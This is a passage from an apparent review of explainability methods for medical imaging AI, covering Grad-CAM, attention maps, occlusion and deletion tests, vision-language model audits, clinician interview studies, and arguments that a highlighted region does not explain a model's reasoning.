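$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k w_k^c F^k_{ij}\right)$$

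The first formula averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of feature map $F^k$ to get that map's weight for the label. The second adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative cells to zero, so the picture does not show evidence against the label.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient across each feature map, which can make it highlight the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has only two cells, one over the lung and one over the word PORTABLE, both with the value 4. The gradient of the pneumonia score is 0.5 at the lung and −0.1 at the word, for an average of 0.2. Grad-CAM gives both cells 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the word is as bright as the lung, even though a stronger response at the word would lower the pneumonia score. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 2.0 for the lung and −0.4 for the word.

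Researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to vision transformers by treating the patch vectors as cells of feature maps. Two of the studies described here reach opposite conclusions about how well this works.

### Attention pooling over tissue slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, and a digital scan of one slide can contain several gigapixels, too many for a network to process at once. Developers therefore divide the scan into patches, often thousands. They usually know the diagnosis for the slide but not which patches contain the tumour.

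Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) offered a solution in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. An image network turns each patch $k$ into a vector $h_k$, and a small scoring network gives the patch the score $w^{\top}\tanh(V h_k)$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from the weighted average of the vectors.

The heatmap shows the attention weights drawn over the slide. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) includes a heatmap for a lung cancer beside the tumour region a pathologist outlined.

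In one respect these maps are easier to interpret than those of a vision transformer. In the basic design, the network processes each patch separately, so a patch's vector contains nothing from the rest of the slide. There is also only one set of weights, and each weight is exactly that patch's share of the average. High weights on tumour tissue can therefore be informative when a model was trained only on whole-slide diagnoses, because those labels don't show where the tumour is.

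But the weight does not show whether the patch made cancer more or less likely. Suppose the classifier adds up one value per patch, positive for cancer and negative against it, after multiplying by the weight:

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed tissue | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Abnormal glands | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Fat | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The total is 0.25, in favour of cancer. The inflamed tissue is the reddest area on the heatmap even though it lowered the score, and the glands that account for the whole positive result are pale. *CHARTER* (2026), a paper on auditing pathology models, cites a design called Additive MIL that avoids this by scoring each patch separately and adding up the scores. Its maps can show how much each patch raised or lowered the total.

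The colour scale can also mislead. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescaled the scores within each slide to run from 0 to 1. Every slide therefore has a patch that scores 1, even a slide with no tumour, and colours cannot be compared between slides. Pathologists reviewed the maps, and the paper treated the maps as qualitative evidence because the training labels covered whole slides and could not validate individual locations.

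Wang and Odabachian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, suggest using attention maps to audit a model. A pathologist can spot at a glance when attention is high on a tissue fold, dead cells or a scanner artefact, which may mean that the model has learned a spurious pattern. They advise against treating the maps as definitive explanations. Such an audit is sensible, but it can only raise suspicion. High attention on tumour cells doesn't show that the model is sound, for the reasons in the table.

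### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

The most common tests check whether a map highlights the area that an expert has marked as diseased. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the expert's region, divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. IoU is strict, since two boxes of the same size that overlap by half score only one third. Another measure, the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest point of the map lies inside the expert's region. A third calculates what share of the map's total value lies inside that region.

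Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease less well than a radiologist did. A larger benchmark, *XBench* (2025), tests vision-language models on 12,601 cases of 36 diseases from seven chest X-ray datasets.

Chung and colleagues compared last-layer attention, Grad-CAM and the Chefer method on four kinds of image: colonoscopy pictures with polyps, breast MRI with tumours, endoscopy pictures of an inflamed oesophagus, and bone X-rays with fractures or metal implants. They trained four ViT-B/16 models on each dataset. One started from random weights, and the other three were pretrained on everyday photographs, one with labels and two without (using DINO and MAE). Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per dataset. To calculate the IoU with these boxes,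 Chung and colleagues kept the brightest 5 per cent of each map and drew the smallest box that contained it.

The scores for the MAE models, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs, were:

| Dataset | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Attention | Chefer | IoU: Grad-CAM | Attention | Chefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Breast tumours | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
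| Oesophagus | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Bone X-rays | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Attention clearly beat Grad-CAM, and the Chefer method scored slightly higher than attention on IoU. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important location and the Chefer method for other purposes. Each dataset has only 50 images, so one image changes the pointing game score by two percentage points, and the smaller differences between attention and Chefer come from one to four images.

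Every method did poorly on the breast images. The measure may be part of the reason, since one stray bright spot in a far corner stretches the tightest box across most of the image. The pointing game avoids this problem because it uses only the brightest point, but that point still missed the tumour in almost two thirds of cases.

A more troubling problem is that the maps depended heavily on how the model was pretrained, a technical choice made before it had processed any medical images. On the polyp images, the three pretrained models were almost equally accurate, at 99.71, 99.64 and 99.57 per cent, but the brightest point of their attention maps fell inside the expert's box in 36, 68 and 96 per cent of cases, respectively. As with the retrained models of patient records, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one version.

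Chung and colleagues also criticised their own use of experts' boxes to score attention maps. In the oesophagus and bone datasets, the diseased region is often large, so a box includes a lot of healthy tissue and a map can score well without being precise. For example, the oesophagus model that started from random values had the lowest accuracy on that dataset, 69.25 per cent, but its attention maps had the highest pointing game score, 98 per cent. Chung and colleagues recommend replacing boxes with outlines that follow the lesion pixel by pixel.

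Even with better outlines, overlap would not measure faithfulness. If a classifier relies on the word PORTABLE, a faithful heatmap would highlight that word and still score zero. Chung and colleagues also acknowledged that judging heatmaps against expert annotations can favor the wrong one when a model uses spurious correlations.

### Hiding parts of the image

To test faithfulness, researchers hide parts of the image from the model. An occlusion test covers one patch at a time and produces a separate importance map to compare with the heatmap. A deletion test hides patches cumulatively, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. If the heatmap is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a faithful heatmap should produce a large area.

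Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its learned values with random ones, then redrew the heatmap. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Some methods failed because their maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, which are there whatever the network has learned. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this check to eight heatmap methods for chest X-rays, and also tested whether the maps highlighted the right location and were consistent between separately trained models. Every method failed at least one test.

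Passing the randomisation check shows only that a map depends on the network's learned values in some way, not necessarily the right one.

Deletion tests are more demanding, but they require choosing a replacement for each hidden patch. Poolpol and colleagues showed how much the results depend on this choice. Their model classified 3D breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They hid patches in four ways: with a value far darker than anything in the scans, one far brighter, each image's own minimum, and by attention masking, which blocks the patch inside the transformer so that no other vector can use it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for two of these methods.

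| Order of deletion | Extreme black fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With the black fill, a random order did about as well as any heatmap. Black squares like these never occur in a real scan, so they probably disrupt the model wherever they are, and the test measures that disruption. Attention masking showed clear differences between the methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did best, with Gradient Attention Rollout ahead over the first 30 per cent of patches and Grad-CAM ahead on insertion. HiResCAM, which is supposed to correct Grad-CAM's averaging, did worse than Grad-CAM.

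Under attention masking, where lower scores are better, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413. Both are well below the 0.512 for a random order, so attention did contain information about what this model used. Rollout's extra computation brought no benefit. To compare attention and rollout fairly with the methods that use the diagnosis, Poolpol and colleagues averaged those methods' maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's score then worsened to 0.475, behind plain attention, which shows that much of its lead had come from using the diagnosis being explained.

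Grad-CAM came last in Chung's study and joint first in this one, but the studies used different models and measured different things. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM's maps were more diffuse than the others. This lowers the overlap with a box but does not necessarily worsen a ranking of patches by their effect on the output. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the label-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, although their deletion scores differed substantially, which looking at the maps would not have revealed.

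Their results come from only one task and one design, and the model was right about only 57 per cent of 116 test scans. They point out that a faithful map should reflect a weak model just as well as a strong one, but the ranking of methods might still change with a better model.

### Vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the image patches enter a large language model along with the question. Developers can display how much attention the model gives each patch as it answers, but the model may also answer from the question alone. For example, "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" has a likely answer even without the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist therefore proposed comparing a model's answers to the real image with its answers to a blank image and to a different patient's image. If the answers stay the same, no heatmap can faithfully explain how the image led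 to them.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for cases where they could be fairly sure which part of an image a model had used. They took chest X-rays on which experts had marked findings with boxes and asked six models whether each finding was present. Then they used an image-editing model to remove the finding from the box. They kept a case only if the model had answered correctly at first, changed its answer after this edit, and kept its original answer after edits to the rest of the X-ray.

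Depending on the model and dataset, only about 1.5 to 20 per cent of questions passed the filter. On one dataset, the general-purpose model Gemma3-4B answered 84.7 per cent of questions correctly, but 3.0 per cent of all questions passed. For MedGemma-4B, a version trained on medical data, 57.9 per cent were correct and 19.9 per cent passed. The questions concerned findings that experts had marked, so the correct answer was always yes, and a model that tended to answer yes would look accurate without using the film much.

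On the cases that passed, Xiong and colleagues compared 11 ways of finding the evidence with the experts' boxes. These are some of the IoU scores for direct yes-or-no answers, in per cent and averaged over the six models:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
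| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |

Gradient-weighted attention appears to lead on two of the three datasets because it marked almost everything. Its regions contained nearly 100 per cent of the experts' boxes on all three, so its IoU was just the share of the marked area that the boxes filled. Plain attention marked small regions that missed most of the evidence.

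Attention's low scores come partly from the rule for turning a map into boxes. Xiong and colleagues initially kept only the top tenth of each map's non-zero values. When they tuned this threshold for each method and model, the average IoU of the best attention head rose from 14.0 to 25.3, almost level with occlusion at 25.8, though even the tuned scores are low. The threshold has nothing to do with the model under test, so its large effect is a reason to distrust small differences in score between heatmap methods.

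The filter shows only that the model needed the marked region. The model may have used other regions as well, and a map that correctly includes them gets a lower score.

### The audit of July 2026

An audit of medical vision-language models published in July 2026 needed no filter because it measured directly which patches mattered. The auditors divided each chest X-ray into a 16×16 grid, hid the 256 patches one at a time, and recorded which ones changed the answer. They compared this occlusion map with the model's attention map using Spearman's $\rho$. Like Kendall's $\tau$, it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They also measured the overlap with radiologists' boxes on 637 cases from the PadChest dataset, and the share of map mass inside radiologists' outlines on 643 cases from CheXlocalize.

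The audit covered three variants of MedGemma-4B, the radiology models LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent-2-3b, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. For comparison, the auditors ran the same tests on two ordinary X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They counted a heatmap as faithful only if the model used the image and concentrated its attention on the patches whose removal changed the answer.

No vision-language model met both conditions. MedGemma and Qwen3-VL used the image, but their attention correlated negatively with the importance of the patches ($\rho$ = −0.098 for the base version of MedGemma). LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so hiding patches had almost no effect, and the correlation was between two signals that were both close to zero. The audit needed two conditions because LLaVA-RAD would have looked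 like the most faithful of the three on correlation alone.

The maps also did badly on location. They never overlapped the radiologists' boxes more than they overlapped boxes that the auditors had shifted or placed at random. At most 22 per cent of a map's mass lay inside the radiologists' outlines. The two classifiers passed all the tests, and the auditors concluded that the fault lay with the vision-language models' heatmaps, not the evaluation.

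The main result is convincing, but some of the wording overstates it. A $\rho$ of −0.098 is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the rankings, so "unrelated" is a better description than "opposed". On another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations were slightly positive and also close to zero, so the negative sign does not seem to be a stable property of these models. The distinction hardly matters to a doctor, because a map unrelated to the evidence is no more useful than one weakly opposed to it.

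The 22 per cent figure also needs a baseline. If an outline covers a tenth of the film, a uniform map has 10 per cent of its mass inside it. For a small nodule, 22 per cent could mean that the map is fairly concentrated. The comparison with shifted and random boxes is more informative because it includes a baseline.

Occlusion is an imperfect standard too. Hiding 1 patch in 256 may change little when a finding spreads across a whole lung, because the neighbouring patches still show it. Larger patches would hide more, but the auditors used mainly one grid size, with a coarser 8×8 grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory. They also varied the colour of the hidden patches, which had mattered so much in the breast MRI study, and no colour produced a positive correlation.

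The classifiers' success shows that a model can pass these tests, but not why the vision-language models failed, since the classifiers differ from them in design, training and type of output. All the models were small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because the companies that sell the largest models generally don't release their attention weights.

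Plain attention did beat a random order in the breast MRI classifier, so the audit's findings may not hold for every kind of network. The difference may arise because a classifier computes its output directly from the classification token, whose attention weights the map shows, while a vision-language model passes the image through many layers of a language model before it produces a word.

### Attempts at repair

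Some researchers try to correct where the model attends. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* reports that vision-language models give unusually large vectors to background patches, which draws attention away from disease. Its method uses a heatmap from the model itself to strengthen the disease-related parts of the image and suppress the background. The paper reports 20.74 per cent better localisation than the best earlier method on three chest X-ray datasets. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* describes a related method, VGRefine, which first combines the attention heads most sensitive to the image and discards their weaker weights, then blocks the model's attention to the discarded areas while it answers. The paper reports the best results to date on six sets of medical image questions.

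These methods change how the model works, so better localisation or more correct answers are worthwhile in themselves. But these gains don't show that the new map explains the new answer. To show that, the altered model would have to pass its own occlusion test.

Xiong and colleagues gave up on attention altogether. Their method, MedFocus, finds 11 anatomical regions on the film, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching it to a normal X-ray on which those regions are already marked. It blacks out the box around each region $c$ in turn and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes, adding up the losses over the answer's text pieces $y_t$:

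$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\left(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original film and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the film without region $c$. Each probability also depends on the question and the preceding text. The region with the largest $\Delta_c$ is the explanation. This is an occlusion test that uses anatomical regions instead of small squares, with the advantage that the result is a named region.

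MedFocus had an average IoU of 37.9 per cent, well above the tuned scores of attention and ordinary occlusion. Its advantage depends on the size of the finding. On ImaGenome it scored 54.3 against 22.2 for ordinary occlusion, both without tuning, but on VinDr-CXR, where the experts' boxes are much smaller, it scored only 14.9 against 13.6. MedFocus can mark nothing smaller than its anatomical regions, so it will miss the exact position of a small nodule, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. To check that the drop in the answer's probability was not caused by the blacking-out itself, they hid a box of the same size elsewhere on the film, which lowered the probability far less.

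*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) tries to replace the blurred heatmap with a sharp cut-out of the evidence. For each image $x$, it trains a small network for a few seconds to produce a mask $m$ that keeps some pixels and blanks out the rest. The training rewards masks that keep the classifier's internal values and output close to those for the full image, and penalises masks that are large, grey or ragged. A further loss term requires the classifier to return the same label when the blanked-out area is filled with random content.

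They demonstrated Med-CAM on breast tissue slides, skin lesions, brain MRI and photographs of the retina, with a different classifier for each. In the published examples, the masks follow the borders of tumours and skin lesions closely. On the tissue slides, average classifier confidence rose from 85 per cent for the full images to 96 per cent for the cut-outs, and on the skin images from 75 to 93 per cent.

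This rise is doubtful evidence of faithfulness, although Suhail and colleagues present it as a success. Their training explicitly rewards high confidence in the predicted label, so the rise is partly a result of that training. If the cut-out reproduced the classifier's decision, the confidence would have stayed near 85 per cent. The mask may have removed evidence against the label, which a doctor would want to see. Alternatively, the classifier may have responded to the outline of the cut-out, which it receives as a ragged hole in a black image.

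A mask that is sufficient for the output may not be the only one, just as the attention weights on a clinical note were not unique. Training the masking network several times on the same image and comparing the masks would be an easy way to check. The published comparison with Grad-CAM is visual and covers only skin images. Suhail and colleagues do not report how much the masks overlap with experts' outlines, nor do they report any test with clinicians.

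## What clinicians ask for and what a marked region leaves out

Few researchers who develop explanations for medical AI ask doctors what they want to know. For *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Only 5 per cent tested the explanations both by calculation and with physicians. A few studies have instead started by interviewing or surveying clinicians.

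### What clinicians say they need

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. In each interview, the intensive-care clinicians imagined a model that warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined one that classified a patient who looked well as high-risk.

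The clinicians wanted explanations largely to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which variables had driven the prediction, for the individual patient and for patients in general, and how the patient's condition had changed over time. They also wanted to know what the model had missed, such as part of the patient's history that it never received. They would accept an imperfect model if they knew where it fell short.

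The clinicians also asked for a certainty score, and suggested that the software could report only predictions with very high certainty, because they already faced too many alarms. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should also offer a few practical steps, such as a possible treatment or further data to collect. All ten clinicians came from one hospital and already knew about machine-learning tools, so their wishes may not be typical.

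Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) began *CheXplain* with the explanations doctors already give each other. They surveyed 39 referring physicians, who send patients for X-rays, and 38 radiologists, who interpret the films. Both groups said radiologists most often explain a result by comparing the film with the patient's earlier images or with another type of scan. Eighteen participants also mentioned differential diagnoses, the other conditions that could account for what the film shows.

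The referring physicians surveyed about a hypothetical AI radiologist also wanted marks on the film, so clinicians do ask for locations. But they expected to need an explanation mostly when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure who was right. A mark is of limited help then, because two doctors who disagree about a pale patch are usually both looking at it already.

Xie and colleagues distinguish explanation, which describes how the software got from the film to its result, from justification, which supports the result with outside information such as an earlier film or the prevalence of a disease. They found that referring physicians cared more about justification, and radiologists more about explanation. A justification can be medically sound without being faithful to how the software reached its result, and users may not notice the difference. Six people, two of them medical students,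 tried a prototype that displayed the patient's earlier films beside the AI's results. Two of the six thought the AI had analysed those films too, although it had received only the current one.

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands about predictions from tabular records. They showed them three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual (the smallest change to the patient's data that would change the prediction) and a set of short weighted rules. Most interviewees preferred the scores because they could take them in at a glance. But that simplicity made some of them suspicious, and one found such a chart almost "not believable" for a complex decision.

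One interviewee objected that a counterfactual draws attention to a different patient. The rules gave clinicians a concrete basis for decisions, but two of ten thought a long list would be too much to use on the spot. The interviewees wanted to know how certain each prediction was. About half brought up the model's background without prompting, including its training data and how its developers had validated it.

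Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, compared attention weights directly with the alternatives. Their model used admission notes from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They showed 32 US clinicians four explanations:

- The 30 per cent of words with the largest attention weights.
- Words highlighted by LIME, a method that alters or removes words and records how the prediction changes, with one colour for death and another for survival.
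- Three similar patients from the training data.
- A short text by the language model GPT-4, with the main reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

Fifteen participants preferred GPT-4's text, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked the attention weights first. Twenty-one complained that the words highlighted by attention had little to do with the outcome, and several were bothered by highlights on "of" and "with". Nurses made up 78 per cent of the sample and physicians 9 per cent, so the results mainly reflect nurses' preferences.

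The popularity of GPT-4's text is not evidence that it faithfully explains the other model's prediction. GPT-4 received the note and the prediction, then wrote reasons for and against the prediction, so its text shows what GPT-4 could find in the note rather than how the other model made the prediction. Hou and Wang also checked the examples for obvious errors beforehand, which may have made every method look better than it would in daily use. Some participants also wanted the text to include more, such as confidence levels and references to clinical protocols.

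### Five requirements

These studies suggest five things an explanation should contain. The table applies them to the invented case of the 67-year-old woman with a cough, with some new details.

| Requirement | Support in the studies | Possible answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| The finding and its features | Requests for the variables behind a prediction in Tonekaboni and colleagues | Consolidation in the right lower lobe, with air-filled airways visible inside it |
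| Evidence against | LIME's two colours and GPT-4's reasons against the outcome in Hou and Wang | The lobe has lost some volume, which is less typical of pneumonia |
| Alternatives considered | Differential diagnoses in Xie and colleagues | Partial collapse of the lobe, perhaps from a tumour blocking the airway |
| Uncertainty | Requests for certainty scores in Tonekaboni and colleagues, Röber and colleagues and Hou and Wang | Of 100 patients with a score of 0.87, about 87 have pneumonia |
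| What to do next | Practical steps in Tonekaboni and colleagues | Compare with an earlier film, and repeat the X-ray after treatment |

The need for evidence against the output has the weakest direct support, since participants responded well to such evidence but rarely asked for it separately. Still, it follows fairly naturally from the other needs, because a doctor who doubts the output needs to know whether anything in the film supports the doubt.

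The AI's scores are a reliable guide to its uncertainty only if the developer has checked them against real outcomes. Even then, a number may not be enough. A radiologist who helped to design the CheXplain prototype asked why the AI was only 90 per cent sure and wanted to see what made up the remaining 10 per cent. The prototype therefore showed the X-ray in a row of others with the same finding, sorted by how probable the AI judged the finding to be in each.

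An attention map gives part of the first answer, the position of the finding, and none of the other four.

### Why a location is not a reason

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that even a heatmap in the right place leaves the most important question to the reader. Their argument has four steps:

1. A heatmap shows how important each region was to the output.
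2. A single region contains many features, some medically relevant and some not.
3. The same map is therefore compatible with several accounts of what the model used.
4. The reader has to choose between these accounts, and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.

A map that highlights the right place will therefore tend to reassure a doctor whether or not the model used a sound feature. This is true even when the map accurately shows which region the model used, so better faithfulness scores would not solve the problem.

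The pneumonia case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the pale patch in the woman's lung has two features. Let $a$ be 1 if the patch shows consolidation and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be 1 if the patch has the fine grain that a mobile X-ray machine leaves on its films. One classifier responds only to consolidation and another only to grain:

$$f_1 = 0.10 + 0.77a, \qquad f_2 = 0.10 + 0.77b$$

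On the woman's film both features are present, so both classifiers return 0.87. Hiding the patch removes both features, and both outputs fall to 0.10. An occlusion test gives the two classifiers the same map, with a drop of 0.77 at the patch, and the map is faithful for both. Their behaviour on other films is very different:

| Film | Consolidation classifier | Grain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, mobile machine | 0.87 | 0.87 |
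| Pneumonia, fixed machine | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Clear lung, mobile machine | 0.10 | 0.87 |

A sharper map would not separate the effect of the grain from that of the consolidation, because both occupy the same pixels. Separating them would require changing one feature while leaving the other alone.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is a psychological claim, and these studies offer suggestive but limited evidence for it. Jin and colleagues had six trainee neurosurgeons judge heatmaps of brain scans and observed that the trainees tended to assume the maps were completely faithful. The trainees then accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked.

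A medical student who tried CheXplain praised the marks on the film because "it tells you exactly what's there, where, and why". But the marks contained no information about why. Xie and colleagues had also taken the prototype's explanatory material from existing data and reports or prepared it by hand with a radiologist, rather than deriving it from the classifier. Babic and colleagues (2021) call this false impression of understanding a model "ersatz understanding" in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*.

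The argument is weaker where a region contains only one plausible feature. A highlighted word in a clinical note, such as "intubated", already names a finding, and so does a high score for age in a table. This may be partly why clinicians liked LIME and SHAP. In images, a mark on a thin fracture line is less ambiguous than a highlight over half a lung. When a map corresponds to a known feature, the feature's name provides much of the explanation. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of AI for detecting cancer of the gullet, recommends maps that correspond to known features, such as irregular small blood vessels or the boundary line of a lesion.

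Some outputs need almost no explanation. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* points out that a physician can check an outline of the heart by looking at it, without understanding the network that drew it. A diagnosis or prognosis is harder to check this way, and the guide recommends much more explanation for those.

### Findings that are absent

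Radiologists often report that a finding, such as fluid around the lung, is absent. An attention map cannot easily show an absence, because its weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the film matches the question.

*RadZero* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CARZero, an earlier model that scores how well a chest X-ray matches a sentence. The X-ray showed a pleural effusion on the right and none on the left. For the sentence "There is right effusion", the model returned a probability of 0.560, and its attention map highlighted the lower right lung. For "There is left effusion", the probability fell to 0.048, but the map still highlighted the lower right lung.

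The second answer is correct, but the map highlights the wrong side. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have found the fluid on the right, recognised that it did not match the word "left" and therefore given a low score. They point out that this interpretation requires knowing the true diagnosis. It also illustrates the fourth step in the argument above, because it credits the model with sensible reasoning that the map does not show. The model might equally respond to any effusion and produce the low score in some other way. Hiding the right lung and checking whether the score for a left effusion changes would help to show which explanation is right.

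Their own model, RadZero, replaces the attention map with a similarity map. It represents each patch $k$ of the film by a vector $v_k$ and the sentence by a vector $t$, and computes

$$\cos(v_k, t) = \frac{v_k \cdot t}{\|v_k\| \, \|t\|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and the patch values do not have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low at once. On another film with an effusion on the right, RadZero scored "There is right effusion" at 0.946 and highlighted the correct area. It scored "There is left effusion" at 0.125, and the map for that sentence was dark.

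A dark map is a sensible way to display an absent finding, and the sentence names the finding, which an attention map does not do. Park and colleagues also present the similarity map as an account of why the model reached its conclusion, but this claims too much. The map shows how well each patch matches the word "effusion", not which property of the patch produced the match. As in other transformers, each patch's vector also contains information from the rest of the film.

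### Diagnoses that need several scans

Many diagnoses depend on comparing images. Jin and colleagues studied gliomas, a type of brain tumour, which their model classified as low-grade or high-grade from four types of MRI scan. These were plain T1, T2 and FLAIR, which bring out different properties of the tissue, and T1C, a T1 scan taken after an injection of contrast dye.

The doctors in their study did not treat the four scans equally. One reported spending 90 per cent of the reading time on T1C. A useful explanation therefore has to show which scan mattered as well as where in it to look. The network merges the four scans in its first layer, and Grad-CAM works from a later one, so it produces a single map for all four and cannot show which scan mattered.

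Jin and colleagues proposed a score that covers both requirements:

$$\mathrm{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m \, p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

For each type of scan $m$, $p_m$ is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the tumour, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of that type of scan to the model. This importance is calculated as in SHAP, from the accuracy lost when scans are removed. A heatmap gets a high score only if it marks the tumour on the scans that the model relied on.

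They also built artificial images with the evidence in known places. The tumour's shape on T1C always matched the correct grade, while its shape on FLAIR matched it 70 per cent of the time. When they tested the model on images where the two scans contradicted each other, it followed T1C almost every time. A good heatmap should therefore have marked the tumour on T1C. The best of 16 heatmap methods scored 0.49 out of 1, and Grad-CAM scored 0.02.

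Doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for such a test. One doctor gave a heatmap 75 out of 100, saying it marked the tumour well on FLAIR but should have prioritised T1C. If the model relied on FLAIR, the heatmap was right, and the doctor's complaint was about the model rather than the map. The doctors also agreed very little about which maps were good.

Even four perfect maps would leave out the comparison between scans. A high-grade glioma often takes up the contrast dye, so it is brighter on T1C than on plain T1. Old blood can be bright on both. Suppose a tumour has a brightness of 0.3 on T1 and 0.9 on T1C, while a patch of old blood measures 0.9 on each. The difference, which indicates dye uptake, is 0.6 for the tumour and 0 for the blood. A model that calculates this difference uses the same spot on both scans in either case, so its maps can mark that spot on each scan without showing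 that it is brighter on one of them. The short sentence "The lesion takes up contrast" gives the reason directly.

A marked region also leaves out comparisons over time. A radiologist may dismiss a pale patch because it looked identical two years ago, and a mark on today's film can't show that.

### Using maps to catch errors

The argument against maps is weaker when a map highlights a region that could not contain legitimate evidence. If it highlights the word PORTABLE on the image, the reader does not have to guess which medical feature the model used, because that region contains none.

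DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found this kind of error in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, but the positive and negative films came from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, could help a network predict the label. The networks did very well on films from the same sources and much worse on films from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as parts of the lungs. A second network, which altered films to look either more or less like COVID-19 cases, changed some of the same markers.

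This is a success for heatmaps, but it depended on several conditions. The map has to be faithful enough for the particular model, which the developer must check with an occlusion or deletion test. The shortcut also has to be in a different part of the image from the disease. Text in a corner meets this condition, but the grain in the earlier example overlaps the disease, so the map doesn't reveal it. The developer needs to examine many films, because one odd map may be noise. If the maps highlight a marker, someone still has to remove it and measure whether the output changes to confirm that the model relies on it. As with pathologists' audits of tissue slides, a map that highlights the right place does not rule out a problem with the model.

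Maps might also help to check the side or site of a finding. If a model reports fluid on the left and the map for that finding highlights the right, the output, the map or the orientation of the film may be wrong. This check makes sense only if the map is specific to the finding and the model reports the finding as present. In the CARZero example, the map for a left effusion highlighted the right, but the model had correctly reported no effusion on the left.

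According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, clinical practices already use heatmaps for quality assurance when AI helps read chest X-rays. Since these maps locate disease less accurately than radiologists do, many mismatches are likely to be false alarms. A practice would need to know how often the check catches a real error and how often it interrupts a doctor over a correct result.

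### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that rigorous validation, including tests on data from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They advise against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. Medicine already relies on validation without explanation to some extent. Three of the eight clinicians whom Röber and colleagues asked about trust said that it comes automatically once a device has been tested and approved, and compared this to relying on laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works.

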